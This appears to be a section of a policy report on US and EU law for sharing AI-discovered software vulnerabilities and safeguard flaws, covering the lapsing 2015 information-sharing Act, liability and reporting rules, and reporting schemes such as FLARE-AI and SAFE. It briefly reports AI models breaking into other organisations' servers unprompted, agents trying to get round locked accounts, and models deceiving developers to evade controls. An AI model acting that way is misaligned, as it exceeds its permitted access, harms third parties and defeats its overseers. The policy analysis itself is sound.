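### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. The law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again for several days before a spending bill extended it to 30 September 2026. In September, Congress extended it again, to 11 December.

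The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped companies that had kept sharing during the lapse, but they couldn't have known then that a renewal would cover them. Companies that share before an expiry date are safer, because the Act still protects anything done under it while it was in force.

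Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the information-sharing law over an issue that has little to do with vulnerabilities. He wants Congress to also adopt an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social-media companies to restrict speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked on 1 November for the annual defence bill to include a ten-year renewal. The House version included one, but the Senate version did not.

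On 8 December, three days before the next expiry date, House leaders introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. Matishak (2026) also reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that Democrats will control the Senate next year and that Maggie Hassan is expected to replace Paul as the committee's chair. Hassan co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so the blockade may end in 2027.

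There is little evidence that the lapse reduced sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said that some organisations had stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned, but he didn't name them or say how many there were (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Both accounts could be true if established members kept sharing while more cautious companies waited.

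The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that the market for security services might collapse without the Act's authorisations. Nothing like that seems to have happened during the first, six-week lapse, but companies may have expected a quick renewal. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect.

Legal protection also hasn't been enough to make companies share. Participation in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing system fell sharply after 2020, even though the Act was in force.

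Donald McFarlane of the security firm Xcape told Alger that the stalemate makes private partnerships look more attractive. But their members still rely on the 2015 Act for immunity and the antitrust exemption when they share information with one another.

### What the Act leaves exposed

The first gap concerns contracts. The Act lets companies share "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but it leaves existing and future contracts intact. If a bank lets an AI company scan its private code under a contract that forbids the company from revealing what it finds, the company can't send a flaw to Gold Eagle without the bank's permission. In *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026), lawyers advise companies to look for such restrictions before they take part.

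The same respect for contracts can help a company that shares an indicator, because a private recipient must obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on it. If a developer tells the phone maker about the image bug on condition that it keeps quiet until the patch is out, both law and custom require the phone maker to comply.

The second gap concerns lawsuits over known flaws. A plaintiff could use the date on a company's report to a clearinghouse to show that the company knew about a flaw in its own product for months before fixing it. The exemption from public-records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy. The recipient has a similar worry, because the Act creates no duty to act on a warning but doesn't remove duties under other laws.

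Such lawsuits may become easier in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a missing security update can count as a defect. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, so people could not use the directive to sue the volunteers, but they might be able to sue the phone maker.

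However, keeping quiet doesn't necessarily help a company that fears these lawsuits, because its staff's emails and bug tracker may already show when it learned of the flaw. A prompt report and a fix would at least help show that the company took the flaw seriously.

#### Testing other people's systems

The third gap is that the 2015 Act protects sharing but not the testing that produced the finding. A company that downloads the image library and attacks its own copy faces little legal risk. If its model breaks into someone else's server, as Claude did in some of the incidents Anthropic reported, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply. Telling the government doesn't excuse the break-in, and the 2015 Act even allows agencies to use shared information to prosecute offences under the computer fraud law.

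The legal risk is smaller for honest testing. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of unauthorised access, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that file civil lawsuits. Its good-faith standard is also awkward to apply when a model attacks a server without being told to.

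Copyright law also forbids breaking technical locks on software. The Library of Congress allows exceptions for three years at a time, including one for good-faith security research. In 2024 it declined to add one for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output, partly because the obstacles to that work came more from platforms' control over accounts than from copyright law.

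*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, examined ten bills in seven states and found no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Connecticut's law comes closest to providing one, because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, but a developer can still refuse to help with the test.

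### SolarWinds and Google+

Companies worry about securities law because investors can sue them for concealing something important about their security. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, cited the SolarWinds case as a warning when speaking to GovCIO Media & Research about Gold Eagle.

In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, which companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The agency accused them of praising the company's security in public while staff described serious weaknesses in private, and quoted internal messages and presentations as evidence.

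The case alarmed security staff, who have to write candidly about flaws to get them fixed. They might write less down if those documents could support a fraud case against them personally. A company might also fear that a detailed report to a clearinghouse would be used as evidence against it.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company had told investors after the attack. The judge also rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. The main surviving claim was that a security statement on the company's website had been false. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good, but said this didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds had already agreed to pay $26 million to settle a separate shareholder lawsuit.

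The surviving claim in the SEC's case concerned the difference between what SolarWinds told the public and what its staff knew. The case was not about sharing a flaw with the government. The 2015 Act would have given SolarWinds little protection, because it restricts how regulators use information that companies share under it, and the SEC was relying on the company's own records.

Google's experience is more relevant to flaws that a company finds itself. In March 2018 Google's staff found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data to outside app developers. The company fixed the bug and found no evidence of misuse, but did not disclose it until a newspaper reported it that October. Shareholders sued Google's parent, Alphabet, for leaving the bug out of its reports to investors. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later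 agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

The argument for a CVE record is weakest for a server bug like this one, but Alphabet's silence still led to an expensive settlement. The settlement doesn't prove that Alphabet broke the law, and most server bugs are too minor to matter to investors. But when a bug is serious, a lawyer who recommends secrecy as the safe choice may be wrong.

### Can a contract protect Gold Eagle's contributors?

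Barney told GovCIO Media & Research that there was limited detail about how companies would be protected if they reported flaws voluntarily. That could make them hesitate to report, especially if nobody has fixed the flaw yet.

*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that terms of participation could protect contributors if the 2015 Act expires or doesn't clearly apply. A contract would also help protect contributors from the agencies themselves, because the Treasury and CISA could promise to keep reports confidential, delete them after a set period and use them only to repair flaws.

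But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Gold Eagle's terms couldn't stop a shareholder or an injured customer from suing. They couldn't exempt competitors from antitrust law either. The government also can't promise to ignore the public-records law, although that law already exempts confidential business information, which might cover many reports.

An older statute, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, could help with some of these problems and has no expiry date. If a company voluntarily submits qualifying information to the Department of Homeland Security and expressly asks for protection, the department must keep it out of public-records releases. Other people generally can't use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit, though they can use the same facts if they obtain them elsewhere.

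The definition of this information, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Definitions*, includes non-public assessments of how vulnerable critical infrastructure is. A flaw in software that controls power stations would probably qualify, but a flaw in an obscure image library might not unless the company could show that critical infrastructure depends on it. Biological jailbreaks would also be hard to fit under this law.

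### What companies have to report

Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told Alger that the United States had bet on voluntary sharing, in contrast to the EU's strict reporting rules. The difference is smaller for flaws that nobody has exploited, because the main reporting laws apply only once something has gone wrong.

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it |
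|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An attacker has exploited a flaw in the manufacturer's product, or a severe incident has affected its security | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA |
| SEC rules for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
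| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | State regulators |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European rule covers software and devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in its product without the system owner's permission. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning about the exploitation and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

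Suppose OpenAI's staff find a bug in a coding tool that European programmers install. OpenAI doesn't have to report the bug if nobody has exploited it, and under the law's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing don't count as exploited. If OpenAI then finds that an intruder used the bug last week, it has 24 hours to send the early warning. China's 48-hour rule applies whether or not anybody has exploited the flaw.

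A purely hosted chatbot is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers remote services mainly when an installed product needs them to work. Companies may also report unexploited flaws voluntarily, but a company that already reports to the maintainers would gain little unless it wanted a European authority's help.

#### The AI laws

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines critical safety incidents to include death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that a developer's staff find in a test falls far below that threshold.

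One category of reportable incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is the closest SB 53's incident rules come to covering undisclosed model flaws, but they would still miss nearly all jailbreaks, because in those a user deceives the model.

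SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of their assessments. They must regularly send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might be serious enough to change one of these assessments. The developer could then have to mention the greater risk, but the law wouldn't require a separate report for each flaw.

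The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models adds deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Under the code, developers also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and this report may describe weaknesses in general terms.

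#### A duty that starts in December 2027

The part of the Cyber Resilience Act that comes closest to requiring companies to share internal findings doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must tell whoever makes or maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must share the code where appropriate. It must also publish information about flaws in its own products once it has released a security update, though it may delay this to give users time to install the update.

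If the phone maker's staff found the image bug, they would have to tell the two volunteers even if no attacker had used it. An AI company would have the same duty if it sold an app in Europe that contained the library. But the duty covers only components of a company's own products, so this rule wouldn't require an AI company to tell anyone if its model found the bug while searching open-source code that the company doesn't use.

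## Rules that could make sharing more likely

The law therefore leaves most internal findings to each company's discretion. Four kinds of rule could lead companies to share more of them. Companies can publish their own norms and follow them. The law can protect companies that choose to share. A government or a developer can attach a duty to something companies want, such as a contract or early access to a model. Finally, a legislature can require all companies to report.

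| Rule | Who must report what | To whom, and by when | In what detail | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion under published norms | Nobody by law; each company follows its own policy | Usually the maintainer, by the company's own deadline | As much as the company chooses | Doubt about where and how to report | Reluctance to reveal flaws in its own safeguards |
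| Voluntary sharing with legal protection | Nobody; a company that does share gets protection | A recipient the law names, whenever the company likes | Enough to identify the flaw | Some fear of lawsuits and regulators | Rivalry, embarrassment and the risk of theft |
| Conditional duty | Companies that accept the contract or access, for the findings its terms list | The recipient and deadline in the terms | A standard form | Free-riding among the companies that accept | Companies that can do without the benefit |
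| General legal duty | Every company the law covers, for findings above a set severity | An authority or maintainer, by a fixed date | Whatever the law specifies | The advantage of staying silent, if somebody can detect silence | A reason to search less, and a store of flaws to protect |

Most actual proposals concern outsiders' reports or incidents, so they need adapting before they fit flaws that a company's own staff find.

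### Published norms and a common form

The Internet Governance Project would leave disclosure to widely accepted norms and standards, with the AI industry in the lead. It argues that operators have a financial interest in protecting their networks and know best whether a patch will break something else. It calls the legal obstacles to sharing "a myth" and blames government clearinghouses for failing to provide useful information in time.

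A bank that scans its own code has a financial interest in fixing the flaws it finds. That interest is much weaker when the flaws would harm another company's customers. It may disappear for a software library whose maintainers have left, because each company that uses the code can hope that another will repair it.

Norms also don't help much if someone who wants to report a flaw can't work out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues raised this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the forerunner of FLARE-AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the team tried out its ideas at the hacking conference DEF CON with hundreds of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

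FLARE-AI is an eight-step form that begins with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question blocks the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.

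FLARE-AI then suggests developers, databases and coordinators that might need the report, and converts it into formats their systems can read. The reporter chooses who receives it, or downloads it without sending it to anyone. By default the software keeps no copy, so it does not create another central store of unfixed flaws.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine offered a route to publication. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google bug bounty forms collected this information.

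The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used a prototype of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option, so the team revised the form. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, but the team leaves to future research whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

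A developer's staff could use the FLARE-AI form as easily as outsiders can, and send one report to several rivals at once. But the form only makes reporting easier, and companies rarely keep a jailbreak secret because reporting it is too much work.

### Legal protection and a trusted recipient

The US government has tried before to build a voluntary channel for sharing information about AI flaws. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook that explained how companies could report vulnerabilities and incidents in AI systems, and what the agency would do with the information. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. Axios' *Codebook* (2025) reported that the people behind the playbook credited it to three and a half years of building trust, including exercises where company staff met officials in person. The agency's director and other senior officials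 were due to leave the following Monday, so some of that trust had to be rebuilt with their successors.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as water, finance and healthcare already have centres of this kind, which circulate warnings among their members. The new one would give companies and agencies a formal channel for vulnerabilities and incidents in AI systems, under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No public sign of a launch appears to have followed. (A separate organisation announced its own launch under the same name in October 2025.)

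Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to design the centre well enough that industry wouldn't later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, would rather the government used existing centres, as it says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. That objection is persuasive for ordinary software bugs but weaker for jailbreaks, because the Frontier Model Forum's channel is closed to most developers.

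Creating a new centre would not in itself provide legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced an advisory council whose members could discuss incidents with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The charter of the new council, ANCHOR-CI, omits the legal protections that allowed this, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said that industry leaders had relied on those protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities. The Internet Governance Project considers legal fears a myth, but it and Weiss are talking about different things. An executive may worry about what a frank discussion reveals even if exchanging technical data is lawful.

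On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stressed that these were possible approaches and that the group had adopted no rule.

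### What aviation does differently

The best-known example of protected reporting comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine American pilots and suspend their licences, created a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, and by August it had signed an agreement for them to be collected by the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences.

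A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. NASA then deletes anything else that might identify the people involved, and also removes company names (NASA, 2021). The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

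The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years, and the event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

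This immunity gives pilots a reason to report, because the FAA may find out about the mistake anyway. Under a similar arrangement for AI, developers could report safeguard flaws to an institute that tests models but can't restrict them, and the agencies that can restrict them would agree not to act on the report alone. Staff who remember the suspension of Fable 5 might then write more candidly. The government would have to keep an exception for grave dangers, as the FAA does for crimes and accidents, and companies would want to know in advance which dangers qualify.

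The comparison with aviation is much weaker for flaws that attackers can exploit. NASA can publish what it learns because a report of a confusing runway sign, for example, helps pilots and is of little use to anyone with bad intentions. A published report of an unfixed flaw may help attackers before anyone can fix it.

Removing names is harder too. NASA can delete an airline's name from a report without losing the lesson, but a report about the image library is useless without the library's name. There are also so few frontier developers that a description of a filter might identify its owner.

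The FAA can waive fines because it imposes them. No agency can similarly protect AI companies from the losses they fear most, because it cannot stop customers from leaving or a rival from benefiting.

#### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system as a model. It describes that system as a way to analyse "flight accidents", but NASA tells people not to submit accident reports to it.

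SAFE members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that they would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. They would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and other evidence. A company would still have to report an incident if it had thought the environment was simulated, which is an easy mistake to make when testing agents.

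The draft shares NASA's emphasis on learning but can't include the FAA's waiver, because a private group has no penalties to waive. Its early public reports would also give members less anonymity than pilots have. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, are not members of the alliance.

SAFE is nevertheless promising for near misses involving agents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says these would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published". If a developer reports that its agent tried to get around a locked account, others can check whether their own agents do the same. An attacker learns fairly little from such a report, so the comparison with aviation fits best here.

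### Duties attached to access or contracts

Developers currently choose who gets early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four employees of the telecoms company Comcast argue that shared public standards should govern that choice. The standards would specify who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access widens, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the rules. The four warn that private decisions can leave parts of critical infrastructure unprotected and give some companies an advantage over their competitors. Comcast would probably be eligible, so it has an interest in the outcome, but so do the developers who make the decisions now.

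Defenders who took part would have to handle the model securely, share lessons promptly and coordinate with their peers. A bank that used such a model to find the image bug could no longer patch its own copy without telling anyone. However, the paper sets no deadline and doesn't define a "lesson", so a bank could perhaps comply by giving a presentation months later. A stricter term might require participants to report any confirmed flaw in shared code to its maintainer within seven days, with steps to reproduce it.

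The developer grants this access, so the duty wouldn't bind the developer's own staff. A government could cover them through its contracts. For example, it could require a company that sells models to federal agencies to tell a testing institute about any severe safeguard flaw within 14 days. A short report without working prompts would usually be enough.

Longpre and colleagues note that federal IT contractors already have to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies. Those policies deal with outsiders' reports, but they are a precedent for using contracts to change how companies handle flaws. The 2015 Act doesn't let agencies make a contract depend on sharing, so they would need another legal basis to require it.

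Under conditional duties, a company gets something in return, and competitors who want the same contract accept the same terms. In the CVE pilot, for example, a company has to meet extra requirements in exchange for the right to assign CVE numbers. But companies can decline. A developer with weak safeguards and no government customers would have no duties, and foreign developers would mostly stay outside the scheme. Officials could also use large contracts as leverage to ask for more than the published terms require.

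### A duty on everyone

A general duty to report flaws would cover the companies that refuse every voluntary scheme. It would also make reporting less embarrassing, because a company's flaws would appear alongside everyone else's.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats several choices as separate, including whether a regulator receives the reports, which events must be reported, and whether there is also a voluntary channel. A legislature could therefore require reports of the most serious flaws and leave the rest to a protected channel. Aviation combines the two, and its voluntary programme doesn't replace any report that pilots have to make.

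Rules would be much harder to enforce for internal findings than for incidents. An incident usually has a victim who may complain, but a flaw that staff find and quietly fix may leave no trace outside the company. In the earlier game between two companies, a company that expected embarrassment was 3 units worse off if it shared. A fine would change its decision only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeded 3. If one hidden flaw in twenty were discovered, the fine would have to exceed 60, or 20 times what the company gained by staying silent.

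If the deadline for sharing a flaw started when staff confirmed it, a company could avoid large fines by confirming fewer flaws. Starting the deadline when a model first flagged a possible flaw would force companies to send in thousands of unchecked candidates. A sensible duty would cover only confirmed flaws above a high severity threshold, and would need a separate requirement to test for them.

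### Two findings under the four rules

Suppose the two volunteers have abandoned the image library, and an AI company's staff then confirm a serious bug in it. Suppose also that another developer's automated tests find a jailbreak in its model that might work on its rivals' models.

| Rule | Bug in the abandoned library | Weakness in a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Published norms | The company probably reports it for credit, but may wait for a reply that never comes | The developer fixes its own model and may tell nobody |
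| Legal protection | Changes little, because the law already covers such bugs | Removes some legal fears, but rivals still gain |
| Conditional duty | Can require a tested patch and early contact with a coordinator | Can require a confidential report to a testing institute |
| General duty | Guarantees a report, but nobody to write the patch | Reaches every developer, but silence is hard to detect |

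For the library, published norms matter most. Reporting the bug earns the company credit and reveals nothing about its own products, but nobody is left to repair the code. Under a good norm, if a project is clearly abandoned, the company would contact a coordinator on the first day instead of waiting 15 days for an answer, and would bring a tested patch. The coordinator could then find the phone maker and the hospital's supplier, which have engineers and customers and so a reason to adopt the patch.

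There is a case for a legal duty here too, because Anthropic has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet reported, and a statutory deadline might make companies spend more on reporting and less on searching. But a deadline might also lead them to send hasty reports or stop confirming bugs. A condition attached to the CVE pilot would be less risky. For instance, the programme could bar a participant from numbering new findings while it has unreported bugs in abandoned projects that it confirmed more than a month ago.

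The safeguard flaw needs a different rule because the developer loses by sharing it, and norms and forms don't change that. Legal protection would help, particularly for biological jailbreaks, which the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover. But even if protection removed all the embarrassment in the game, sharing would still leave the developer 2 units worse off.

A conditional duty to report, combined with protection for the developer, looks best for severe safeguard flaws. To keep its contract, the developer would have to report these flaws to an institute that can't restrict its models. The institute would warn any rival whose model had the same flaw. Less severe flaws could stay in the Forum's private channel.

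A general duty to share flaws would become more attractive if outsiders could detect when a developer hadn't reported one. An institute that regularly runs the same attacks on many models might notice that one developer's filters had suddenly started blocking an attack that still worked on other developers' models. The institute would then have a reason to ask when the developer had learned of the flaw and whom it had told. The change wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden anything, because retraining can block an attack by accident.
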